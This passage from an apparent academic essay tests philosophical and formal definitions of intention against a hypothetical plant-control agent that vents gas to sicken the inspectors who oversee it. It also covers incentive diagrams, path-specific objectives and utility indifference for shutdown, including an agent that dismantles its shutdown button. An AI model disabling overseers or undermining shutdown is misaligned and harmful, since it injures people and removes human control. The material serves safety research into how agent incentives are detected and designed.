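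Pruss (2022) doubts that the two cases differ even in this way. The mess never threatened the host's plan, because he knew all along that the guests would clean it up. If a threat is anything that would count against the plan when considered on its own, then the trolley's return round the loop is also a threat.

People's judgments about the loop are also less settled than Thomson supposed. According to Otsuka, about 90 per cent of those who took an online test by the psychologist Marc Hauser approved of turning the trolley in the basic case, but only about half approved in a case modelled on the loop.

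At the plant, venting south rather than north resembles the Loop case, because the entire advantage of venting south comes from the inspectors' illness. Venting despite inspectors who would punish it resembles the Party case.

Kamm also bases an argument on Bratman's marks of intention: planning for an effect, trying again after a failure, and avoiding intentions that conflict with it. The bystander in the loop case doesn't have to do any of these things. If the trolley were about to jump over the man on the track, the bystander could decline to give it the extra push needed to hit him. He could even turn the trolley and then try to rescue the man. Liao objects that these conditions are too strict. In Liao's example, a party guest's mortal enemy asks him for a tray of nuts. The guest notices that his enemy is allergic to them and passes the tray. He wasn't looking for a way to kill his enemy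 and won't try again if the man doesn't eat, but he still intends to kill him.

An agent that ranks outcomes would meet Kamm's conditions anyway. Suppose the ordinary gas would leave the inspectors well enough to work, and a stronger dose would make them too sick to work but reduce output. If they halt production only when they detect gas, the agent will use the stronger dose as long as it loses less than 3 units by doing so. If it would lose more, it will filter the gas instead. It also would not vent the gas and then warn the inspectors, because it would lose 5 units if they stayed healthy. Kamm's bystander is innocent because there are things he would refuse to do, but an agent that ranks outcomes refuses nothing that raises the total.

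### Using people and getting them out of the way

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, drew the distinction differently. He called harmful conduct *direct* if the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement contributes to their harm. It is *indirect* if he intends no such involvement for the victims, or if the involvement he intends doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn argued that direct harm isn't always wrong but takes a larger benefit to justify than indirect harm does, because someone who harms directly presumes that the victim is "available for one's purposes".

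Direct harm in this sense includes harm that uses a victim and harm that removes a victim who is in the way. The reason Quinn gives fits the first kind much better. Markoč, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, compares killing an attacker in self-defence with wearing a raincoat. The wearer doesn't use the rain, and would be better off if there were no rain. Somebody who pushes a man in front of a trolley does use him, because the plan depends on his being there.

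The inspectors are an obstacle to the agent. Venting would be worth 103 if the plant had no inspectors, the same as when they are ill. The agent therefore gains only from their absence, whereas an agent that wanted people's bodies or land as material would gain from what they have. It is hard to see how the agent treats the inspectors as available for its purposes when it would achieve those purposes equally well if they had never existed.

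Kamm gives this comparison moral weight. She argues that the host doesn't take advantage of his guests, because by cleaning up they only remove a threat they brought themselves, and he ends up no better off than he would have been without them. Liao thinks that a host who counts on his guests' embarrassment is still manipulating them, and that it would be more respectful to ask for help. The comparison gives an even worse result for overseers. Every overseer is a threat to some plans, and disabling her never leaves the agent better off than if her job hadn't existed, so by Kamm's standard, poisoning an inspector could never count as taking advantage of her.

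Killing people to remove an obstacle isn't obviously any better than using them. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) imagines an enemy country that holds regular referendums on its unjust war and surrenders automatically if support falls below a threshold. A bomber wins by killing enough of the war's civilian supporters. He doesn't need their deaths to frighten anyone, only to remove their votes. McMahan expects most people to condemn this raid too.

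People accept some harms that remove an obstacle, such as killing an attacker. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) explains such cases by *nullifiers*, facts that cancel the usual objection to intended harm. The victim may have consented, may have a duty to bear the harm, or may be guilty of something, as a murderous attacker is. None of these applies to the inspectors, who stand in the agent's way because it is their job to do so.

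### Ill, or only absent?

The agent sends the gas south instead of north to get rid of the inspectors, but it needs them absent, not ill. Bennett raised the same difficulty about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. If they all hid in deep shelters and came out after the war, his plan would work just as well. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. The harm is so close to what the agent needs that it seems absurd to say the agent doesn't intend it, even though the plan doesn't strictly require it.

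The inspectors' illness is more plausibly a means than the civilians' deaths, because it makes the inspectors leave. But an hour of nausea is enough to empty the post, and the permanent lung scarring that some inspectors suffer does not increase output. On a strict reading, the agent seeks only the nausea, and the scarring, which is the worst of the harm, is a side effect.

*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes at length an example from Philippa Foot, the philosopher who devised the original trolley case. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave and traps a party of explorers behind him as the water rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to use it and then say they only wanted to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. She suggested counting anything very close to the aim as part of the aim, but admitted that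 it would be hard to say how close is close enough.

William FitzPatrick's *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* describes two ways to solve the problem. One is to give a principled account of why some harms are too close to the means to count as unintended. The other is to stop asking whether the agent intended the harm itself.

The problem with the first is that it also covers cases that believers in double effect want to excuse. In an example from McMahan's 1994 paper, a woman's only defence against a killer is to use a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say that she may intend only to stop him, although she knows that the flames will kill him. But if death is close enough to seeming dead that the terror bomber counts as intending it, it ought to be close enough to being stopped that she counts as intending it too.

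Quinn's account of direct harm takes the second approach. It counts the harm as direct if the agent aimed to get gas to the inspectors' post and the gas harmed them, whether the agent wanted nausea, lung damage or merely an empty room. This rule covers too much. McMahan imagines a person who asks his wealthy uncle to run out in a storm and roll up the car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. The rule counts this harm as direct because the uncle was harmed through his involvement in someone else's purposes, but the request was nothing like terror bombing.

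Quinn avoided such results by applying his rule only to acts that would violate the victim's rights whatever the agent intended. McMahan answers with a nephew who asks his uncle to go out and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him so that the nephew can inherit. That request violates no right, so Quinn's rule doesn't apply to this nephew's act either.

Fischer and colleagues found a case that the restriction doesn't exclude. Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and would feel awkward with Sam there, so he tells Sam a small lie about music at the coffeehouse. A drunken driver kills Sam on the way. Jack violated a minor right of Sam's to get him out of the way, and Sam died as a result, so by Quinn's definition Jack harmed him directly. Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from the thing that served the agent, and that Sam's absence served Jack but didn't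 kill Sam. But the civilians' seeming dead serves the terror bomber and doesn't kill them either, so this reply also excuses the bomber and raises the question of closeness again.

Jack couldn't foresee the drunken driver, and McMahan's own proposal makes foresight part of the definition. An act falls under the stricter standard if the agent aims to affect somebody and believes that the effect is a harm, is a harm under another description, or will be enough to cause a serious harm or a high chance of one. At the plant, the agent aims to get gas to the post and knows that the gas will make the inspectors ill, so both the nausea and the scarred lungs count as if it had aimed at them. This works better than the other proposals, but it makes the result depend on what the agent believes about people's health. If an agent chose its duct from old records alone, it would have no beliefs about anybody's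 lungs, and its act would not fall under the stricter standard. The proposal also doesn't settle the case where the wind is fixed, because it starts from effects that the agent aims at, and it is unclear whether an agent that would have vented anyway aims to affect the inspectors.

Some defenders of double effect accept the strict reading. Moschella (2023) argues in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* that people intend only their end and the means they take to be necessary for it, however certain the other effects are. On this view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades intends to muffle the blast, not to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shelly Kagan's answer that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, everyone would say the shover intended the harm as a means. The strict reading would also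 rarely count deaths caused by an agent like the plant's as intended, because, as McMahan points out, people's deaths are hardly ever strictly necessary for anything an agent wants.

Markoč thinks that the standard story leaves the terror bomber's intention unclear. The bomber might intend to kill the civilians, to use them without harming them, or to bomb them without caring whether they die. Markoč accepts that the third intention is as bad as intending to kill. It is also the closest of the three to the plant agent's. If a false fire alarm emptied the post just as well at the same cost, the agent would be indifferent between the alarm and the gas. If the alarm cost 0.1 units more, the agent would use the gas. The formal *guarantee test* builds on this kind of comparison.

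### Does intention decide what is permissible?

Thomson and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon deny that an agent's intention normally determines whether it may act. McMahan's 2009 paper defends double effect against them. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military base next to a children's hospital. She says it would be odd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend, as if he had to examine his own mind to find out. In her view, the reasons for and against bombing are facts about the base, the children and the war. McMahan replies that a conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he knows whether he may bomb. He adds that a pilot who already intends to kill the children to spread terror can sensibly ask whether he may bomb *for that reason*, and that the answer is no.

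Thomson also imagines Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her. McMahan answers that Alfred may give it to her but not with the intention of killing her. He adds that what is permissible given the facts can differ from what is permissible given a person's beliefs.

Scanlon objects that people can choose what to do but can't choose which considerations strike them as reasons, and he thinks permissibility applies only to what people can choose. McMahan describes a man who could save a stranger's life with trivial effort. Her need is the only reason to help, and he doesn't see it as a reason. By Scanlon's argument he can't choose to save her, so it can't be wrong to let her die, which is absurd. McMahan says that people who fail to see a reason can deliberate further,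 and that we blame them when they don't.

The plant agent can't do this, because its utility function fixes what counts in favour of a plan. So Scanlon's premise is true of this agent, though it is doubtful for people.

Defenders' reasons for caring about intention also don't carry over easily to the agent. Moschella's main reason is that people shape their characters by what they choose to do in a way they don't by what they merely accept. She ties this to free choice, which she thinks is possible only because basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure. If they had one, the best option would offer everything the others did and more, so there would be nothing to choose. An outcome-ranking agent puts everything it values on a single scale, so by her account it makes no free choices.

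McMahan's case rests on how much of ordinary morality would be hard to explain if intention didn't matter. Most people think that terrorism is wrong and that some wars are just, although just wars also kill civilians. Bennett gave up this difference and allowed that a terror bomber's act may be all right. Other critics judge killing civilians as a side effect just as strictly as terrorism, which in practice implies pacifism. Scanlon tries to keep the difference without appealing to intention, by excusing such killing only when the act brings a military advantage. McMahan answers with the referendum bomber, whose killing of civilians leads to victory without a military advantage. He argues that military advantage matters only as a step to a just victory, so if killing civilians alongside that step is acceptable, it is hard to see why killing them to win without it should be unacceptable.

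This is a defence of beliefs that people already hold, and McMahan admits that if he were designing morality from scratch he might not think of making intention matter. Markoč criticises the main arguments on both sides and concludes that intention is irrelevant to permissibility because every argument for its relevance has failed.

The two bombers also may not differ much as agents. Di Nucci points out that the standard example doesn't specify what they believe. If both think that killing the children would help win the war, it is unclear why only one of them sets out to do it. If only the terror bomber thinks so, the other might have done the same had she shared the belief. This is a guess about people, but it is certain at the plant, because the agent that vents north, with the villagers' illness as a side effect, will vent south as soon as the southern duct opens.

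Someone deciding whether to leave such an agent in charge doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle what the agent may do. McMahan thinks that a commander may send a skilled pilot who privately wants to kill the children, if the raid is justified and the other pilot would miss, because preventing harm matters far more than preventing bad intentions. But what an agent gains from a harm is evidence of what it will do next. For example, an agent that benefits when inspectors fall sick has a reason to delay the ambulance. Markoč allows that intentions can matter indirectly, as a sign of harm to come, and Thomson could agree.

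### Needed, welcome and irrelevant harms

These cases differ in whether the agent would still choose the plan if the harm brought no benefit, and in whether it would use resources to make sure the harm happens.

| Relation of the harm to the plan | Example | Chosen without the benefit? | Would the agent pay for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Villagers, with the southern duct closed | Yes, 101 against 98 | No |
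| Welcome but not needed | Inspectors, with the wind fixed southward | Yes, 101 against 98 | Yes, anything less than 2 units |
| Needed | Inspectors who halt production only if they detect gas | No, 98 against 100 | Yes, anything less than 3 units |

An agent that would drop the plan without the benefit must gain something from the harm, so it will always give up something to secure the harm. A harm can also lower a plan's score, in which case the agent would give up something to prevent it.

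The traditional distinction sorts harms into means and side effects, and a welcome harm fits neither category well. If it counts as a side effect, an agent with a strong enough independent reason for its plan can disable its overseers merely as a side effect, even though it would give up other benefits to keep them ill. If it counts as a means, so does the villagers' illness once a better model includes 0.02 units of benefit from it.

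## Formal tests of what an agent intends

Computer scientists have tried to settle cases like these by calculation. They model how an agent's choices affect the world and how much utility the agent assigns to each result, then look for a rule that identifies which effects the agent intended. Two such rules, from 2018 and 2024, are based on the idea that an agent seeking an effect would lose its reason to act if the effect were going to happen anyway.

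### Causal influence models

A *causal influence model* is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, plus an equation for every variable except the agent's decision. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) divides the variables into the decision, which the agent sets; the utilities, whose expected sum the agent tries to maximize; and everything else. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. The equation for Y computes its value from the variables with arrows into Y and a chance term, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. Given the decision and the chance terms, the equations determine every other variable.

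The plant needs seven variables:

| Variable | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Plan | The agent's decision: filter, vent north or vent south |
| Running output | 100 if the agent filters, 103 if it vents |
| Villagers | Ill if the gas goes north, otherwise well |
| Inspectors | Ill and away if the gas goes south, otherwise at their post |
| Coin | Heads or tails with equal probability, whatever the agent does |
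| Halt | Happens if the coin lands heads and the inspectors are at their post |
| Utility | Running output, minus 4 if there is a halt |

The coin stands for whatever makes the inspectors want to stop production in some weeks and not in others. If the plan is "filter", the utility is 96 on heads and 100 on tails, so the value of filtering is the average, 98. Two chains of arrows lead from the plan to the utility, one through the running output and one through the inspectors and the halt. An arrow also leads from the plan to the villagers, but no arrow leads on from there.

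These equations can also be used to calculate the effect of changing one variable from outside. Such an *intervention* replaces the variable's equation with a fixed value, such as "inspectors away, whatever the plan", and leaves the other equations alone. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions from predictions that rest on correlation, the same distinction that separates causal from evidential decision theory. Finding the inspectors' post empty is evidence that the gas went south, unless the ministry has called the inspectors home.

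### The guarantee test

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) begins with the simple rule that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and nothing if Sibella does. He would still plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Sibella died, but not if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, so by this rule he intends only Rufus's death.

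Now suppose that Louis gains 50 units from each death. He would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, and vice versa. The simple rule then implies that he intends neither death, which is absurd.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention two reasons why the bomb might make no difference to Rufus. He might be wearing a bomb-proof vest, or he might be about to die of a heart attack. With the vest, Louis would not gain from planting the bomb, as in the removal test. With the heart attack, he would gain whether he planted it or not. Their definition uses the second kind of case, in which the outcome is guaranteed, and it allows several outcomes to be guaranteed at once. If Rufus and Sibella were both about to die, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb.

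Formally, suppose that the agent did *a*. It intended to affect a variable *O* if *O* belongs to some set of variables *S* for which

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with every variable in *S* as it would be under *a*)

for at least one alternative action *b*, and no smaller part of *S* passes the same test with any of the alternatives. On the left is the expected utility of what the agent did. On the right is the expected utility of doing something else while an intervention holds the variables in *S* at the values that *a* would have given them. If the right side is at least as large, the agent would lose nothing by switching to *b*, so the effects in *S* account for everything it gained by choosing *a* instead. The alternatives come from a *reference set* that whoever applies the definition has to choose. The requirement that *S* be as small as possible keeps out irrelevant effects, which could otherwise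 join any set that passed.

Louis gains from both deaths. Neither death passes the guarantee test alone, but the two pass together, so he intends both.

### From variables to outcomes

An agent can intend to affect something without intending what happens to it. For example, a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because the cancer will otherwise be fatal, and the patient dies in the operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular outcome only if it considers that outcome possible and no other possible outcome of the same variable has a higher expected utility.

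Ward and colleagues find two faults in this addition and illustrate both with an algorithm that recommends videos and is rewarded whenever the user watches. The algorithm gets its highest reward when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't cause. By the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user is asleep. It therefore intends something it can't influence, and it doesn't intend the ordinary watching for which it picked the video. The plant example could have the same problem. If a strike sometimes kept the inspectors away for longer than the gas does, the agent would intend the strike and not the illness.

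Their own definition drops the comparison with the best outcome. It introduces a *setting*, which is one complete way for chance to turn out. The plant has two settings, heads and tails. An agent that follows policy π (a rule for deciding, which for the plant is just a plan) intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if the outcome belongs to a smallest set that satisfies

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU, with Y as under π in W]

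- U stands for the utility variables, and Σ adds them up.
- E_π is the average over all settings when the agent follows π.
- π̂ is an alternative policy from the reference set.
- Y is the set of variables that the test holds fixed.
- W lists, for each variable in Y, the settings in which it is held at the value π would have given it. In all other settings it follows its usual equation.

Y has to be as small as possible, and so does the list of settings for each variable. Ward and colleagues show why settings are needed using the example of a spy who signals false directions to enemy submarines so that they sail into a minefield. The spy intends that outcome when the signal arrives. If the signal gets lost and a submarine chooses the minefield at random, the spy doesn't intend it, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

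Ward and colleagues also prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intend something it believes it can't affect. Their definition covers only effects that the agent wants. Hal Ashton, who has written informal definitions of intent for algorithms in a legal context, also counts the nearly certain side effects of what an agent wants as indirectly intended.

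### The villagers and the inspectors

With the southern duct closed, the agent vents north, which is worth 101, instead of filtering, which is worth 98. If the villagers were going to fall ill anyway, filtering would still be worth 98. If running output were going to be 103 anyway, filtering would be worth 101, the same as venting, so running output passes the test alone. Adding the villagers' illness to any set of outcomes doesn't change what filtering is worth, so the illness can't belong to a smallest set that passes, and the agent doesn't intend it.

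With the wind fixed southward, the agent vents for 103, and the guarantee has to make filtering worth as much:

| What happens even if the agent filters | Value of filtering |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 98 |
| The inspectors are away | 100 |
| Running output is 103 | 101 |
| The inspectors are away and running output is 103 | 103 |

Only the last row reaches 103, so the smallest set contains both effects. The agent therefore intends the inspectors' absence as well as the extra output. Under Ward and colleagues' refinement, it intends the absence only if the coin lands heads, because on tails the inspectors would not have halted production. This is slightly odd, since the agent chooses before the coin lands and the inspectors are equally ill either way.

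The removal test gave the opposite result, because the agent would have vented for 101 even if the inspectors had stayed at work. But the test has the same problem here as the simple rule has with Louis. If we remove the extra output instead and leave the inspectors ill, venting is worth 100, which still beats 98. So the agent needs neither the extra output nor the absence, and if we counted only needed effects as intended, it would have vented for no reason.

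The removal test measures whether one benefit was decisive, which helps predict what would stop the agent. For example, giving the inspectors gas masks would not stop it from venting. The guarantee test measures whether a benefit is part of what made the plan better than an alternative, which is closer to the question of why the agent acted. If an agent has two reasons that are each sufficient, both are still reasons even though neither is decisive.

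This advantage depends on testing sets of effects. Ward and colleagues' simplified version tests one outcome at a time, and they abandon it because of cases like Alice's. She gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if she got only one of these. The simplified version still appears in later work. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the definition as the practical question of whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to happen regardless, and applies it to the design of algorithms as well as to their choices. At the plant, an agent that knew the inspectors would be away regardless would still vent, because venting would give it 103 rather than 100. By this test, the agent would therefore not intend the inspectors' absence, although by the full definition it does.

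The full definition can also miss a means the agent relies on. In the example of the inspectors who halt production only if they detect unfiltered gas, the agent prefers venting, at 103, to filtering, at 100, only because the inspectors fall ill. Guaranteeing their absence doesn't raise the utility of filtering, because they wouldn't halt production if the agent filtered the gas. Guaranteeing the extra output raises it to 103, so the smallest set contains the output alone. By the guarantee test, the agent doesn't intend to disable the inspectors, though they are the only people who could have deterred it. This matches Kamm's judgment about the host who relies on his guests' indebtedness, and anyone who found that judgment too lenient has the same reason to reject this one.

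### Paths from the decision to the utility

Everitt and colleagues measure something simpler than intention. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision *d* for which

E[U, with X as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[U]

The test keeps the agent's optimal plan but gives X alone the value it would have if the agent had chosen *d*. If this changes the expected utility, the agent's influence over X matters to its goal. Suppose the wind blows south and the agent vents, but the inspectors behave as if it had filtered. They stay at their post, and the utility falls from 103 to 101. Changing the villagers' health in the same way doesn't affect the utility, so by this test the agent has no incentive to influence it.

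The three measures sort the same harms differently:

| Harm | Would the agent vent without its benefit? | Smallest set that makes filtering as good | Change in utility if only these people stayed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers, with the southern duct closed | Yes, 101 against 98 | Running output | 0 |
| Inspectors, with the wind fixed southward | Yes, 101 against 98 | Running output and absence | −2 |
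| Inspectors who halt production only if they detect gas | No, 98 against 100 | Running output | −5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility. Without a path from the decision to X, the agent can't change X, and without a path from X to a utility, changing X can't change the utility. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can likewise intentionally cause an outcome of X only if X lies on such a path, and that for every diagram with such a path, some equations exist under which an agent intends the outcome.

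A path therefore makes intention possible but doesn't establish it. The inspectors who react to gas lie on a path, and the agent has an incentive on their absence, but under the guarantee test it doesn't intend that absence. Ward and colleagues prove that a path is enough for *some* equations by building a model in which utility depends entirely on the variable in question, but real equations need not have that form.

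The incentive doesn't have to favour harm either, because the formula only requires the utility to change, up or down. In the more detailed model, the villagers' illness affects traffic, river water and complaints, which creates a path from the villagers to the utility. When these effects total −0.03, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the villagers' health, but it would gain by keeping them well. Venting north is worth 100.97, and guaranteeing the extra output alone makes filtering worth 101, so the agent doesn't intend the illness. When the effects total +0.02, venting north is worth 101.02. Guaranteeing the extra output alone now leaves filtering 0.02 short, so the illness enters the smallest set and the agent intends it, by the same definition and to the same degree as it intends the inspectors' absence.

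The path condition can rule intention out, and anyone who knows the diagram can check it without knowing any numbers. The main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and gains from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has a reason to change opinions. For instance, it may be easier to predict what emotional users will click on. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original tastes, which removes the arrow from the user's opinions to the reward.

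### Designs that take away the reason

Changing the reward can't always remove an arrow. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that leaves the world as it is and changes how the agent scores its plans. The designers mark part of the world as *delicate*, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then choose a default action. The agent scores each plan as if the delicate part would turn out as it does under the default, while everything else responds to the plan as usual.

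In one experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the agent is instead scored as though the person stayed on the path, the short route earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because the score now starts from a clear path. In a version where the agent moved at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took advantage of the cleared path.

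Suppose the designers of the plant mark the inspectors as delicate and make filtering the default. The score for venting south is now calculated as if the inspectors stay at their post, so it falls from 103 to 101, the same as venting north. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer the duct that makes the inspectors ill, but it has no reason to avoid it. If the southern duct were more efficient by 0.1 units, the agent would vent south. With the wind fixed southward, venting still scores 101 against 98 for filtering, and the inspectors fall ill as before. The design does succeed in the case of the inspectors who react to gas. Their illness no longer counts, so venting scores 98, filtering scores 100, and the agent filters.

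Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. An agent of this kind is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but delicate system to a puzzle box that opens to the right touch but survives use as a mallet. Political beliefs may be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but lungs are not, because gas does them the same damage whether or not anyone aimed it at them.

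The second experiment tested a case without stability, a simulated recommendation service whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The new way of scoring slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it, and accuracy did not fall meaningfully. Even a system that recommended topics at random caused some drift. A system can also cause harm systematically without any incentive to do so. If the posts that interest a user most happen to be the ones that would radicalise him, a system that only tries to interest him will radicalise him.

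The method is also demanding to apply because its designers have to draw the diagram, decide what counts as delicate (an ethical question), and estimate how the delicate part would have turned out under the default. Over several time steps, experiments alone generally can't provide that estimate, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference* in 2010. As *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes it, an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected if it had kept running, so it should neither seek nor avoid shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists what Nate Soares and colleagues wanted from an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its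 normal goal.

At the plant, the designers would credit the agent with the output it loses in a halt. Filtering is then worth 100, and venting in either direction is worth 103. The agent no longer cares whether the inspectors are at their post, but it still vents, and with the wind fixed southward it still makes them ill. The credit also removes the influence of inspectors who react to gas. They can still stop production, but the agent loses nothing in a halt, so it vents even if they are healthy. With path-specific scoring instead of the credit, the prospect of a halt does deter the agent.

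An agent whose utility doesn't depend on its overseers has no reason to protect them when it pursues other goals. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives the case of an agent that finds another use for the parts of its shutdown button and takes the button apart for even a slight gain. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference makes an agent obey shutdown instructions, in a weak sense, but only if the human stays vigilant and able to shut the agent down, and the agent loses nothing by being cautious. At the plant with a fixed wind, the gas violates the first condition, and the second fails because the agent loses 3 units by filtering, the cautious choice. An indifferent agent also doesn't prepare for a shutdown instruction that may never come, so it might build other agents that won't obey one.

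### What the results depend on

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls reaching a consensus an open problem and notes that a standard textbook on multiagent systems described the attempt as "the road to hell". The guarantee test is more exact than most attempts, so it is easier to see where its results come from.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, what an agent intends depends partly on the reference set, the alternatives with which its act is compared. In one of their examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin its new shoes, or save George, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 units to it, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the trouble of saving anybody subtracts 1. It saves George, which yields 9 units, because saving Tom and Jim would yield only 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the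 agent intends to save George. If the set also includes saving Tom and Jim, the agent intends to keep its shoes dry as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want this second result, and suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice. This seems right for the shoes, but it means that a judgment about what the agent should have done helps to determine what it intended.

The plant example has the same problem. Suppose that the agent can vent in either direction and vents south. If the reference set contains only filtering, the test implies that the agent intends both the extra output and the inspectors' absence. If the set also includes venting north, guaranteeing the absence makes the northern plan worth 103, so the absence passes the test by itself and the extra output no longer counts as intended. For the inspectors who react to gas, adding an option can reverse the result. Suppose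 that the agent could also have given them gas masks before venting, a plan worth 98. Guaranteeing their absence raises this plan to 103, so the test now implies that the agent intends the absence.

The choice of variables matters as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model the trolley case where the side track loops back towards the five. They use separate variables for hitting the person on the side track and for that person's death. Only the collision stops the trolley, so the bystander intends the collision and not the death. If one variable covers both, the bystander intends the death. They think a single variable suits a bystander who can't imagine the collision without the death. At the plant, a model with separate variables for the inspectors' nausea and their scarred lungs makes the nausea intended and the scarring a side effect. This is the problem of closeness again, which the formal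 definition leaves to whoever chooses the variables.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) instead uses logic to study side effects. Many logics of intention contain *closure principles*, by which someone who intends one thing also intends certain things that follow from it, so side effects count as intended. The 2025 logic drops several of these principles and takes account of the question the agent is trying to settle. Someone can then intend one of two statements that are always true together without intending the other. The logic can therefore separate intended effects from side effects, but it doesn't yet represent what agents believe or control, and the plant calculations rely on both.

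Ward and colleagues' definition covers a single decision, though that decision can be a policy that fixes every later action in advance. It does not directly cover an agent that vents gas on Monday and chooses separately on Tuesday whether to let an ambulance reach the inspectors. The usual workaround, which Everitt and colleagues mention, is to assume a policy for the later choice and analyse the earlier one as if it were the only one. Whether venting the gas was a means to something on Tuesday then depends on which policy the analyst assumes.

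The inspectors also make decisions, although the plant model represents their behavior with an equation that includes a coin flip. If they expect gas, they might install a remote switch, and then their absence would not benefit the agent. Hammond and colleagues extend causal influence models to several decision-makers whose strategies depend on one another. Such a game can have more than one stable combination of strategies, and the answer to a causal question may depend on which one the decision-makers follow.

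Under this definition, whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on what the agent represents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a different Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car in his agitation, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend this death, and Ward and colleagues explain this by his beliefs, since in his model of the world the pedestrian and the uncle are different people. The agent that learned from old records that halts never follow southern venting has no variable for the inspectors, so it can't intend their absence, even if it reliably gasses them.

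An outside observer usually can't inspect an agent's model, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the test based on behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome in the real world and watches whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They have also tried it on trained systems such as GPT-4. The agent with the old records would fail the first condition, because if somebody permanently sent the inspectors home, it would keep venting south until new records showed that halts had stopped everywhere.

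It is unclear whether such an agent has intentions in any other sense. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, without a model of why. It compares them with a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, in which somebody intends a result if he wants it, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. But it is doubtful that a model-free agent has the required belief, because it doesn't predict what its action will lead to.

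Finally, the result of the guarantee test can change because of drawbacks unrelated to the harm. Suppose the wind is again fixed, venting corrodes the pipes, and the inspectors' absence is worth 2 units throughout.

| Cost of corrosion | Value of venting | Smallest sets that make filtering as good | Does the agent intend the absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | Output and absence together | Yes |
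| 2.5 | 100.5 | Output alone | No |
| 3.5 | 99.5 | Output alone, or absence alone | Yes |

In the middle row, the extra output makes filtering worth 101, which is more than venting, so the smallest set excludes the inspectors' absence. Yet the agent still vents, and it would give up anything less than 2 units to keep the inspectors ill. The instrumental control incentive doesn't have this problem, because the agent's utility would fall by 2 in every row if the inspectors stayed at their post while it vented. Everitt and colleagues' path condition doesn't give the size of this loss, since a diagram without its equations doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

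## How picking the best plan magnifies small benefits of harm

A very weak incentive can determine what an outcome-ranking agent does. As the more detailed model of the plant showed, an agent with two otherwise equally good northern ducts uses the one that makes more villagers ill, even if their illness adds only 0.02 units of output. Suppose gas from one duct drifts over an empty moor and gas from the other reaches the village. The moor duct is then worth 101 and the village duct 101.02, so the agent uses the village duct. It would do so every time even if the benefit were only a millionth of a unit.

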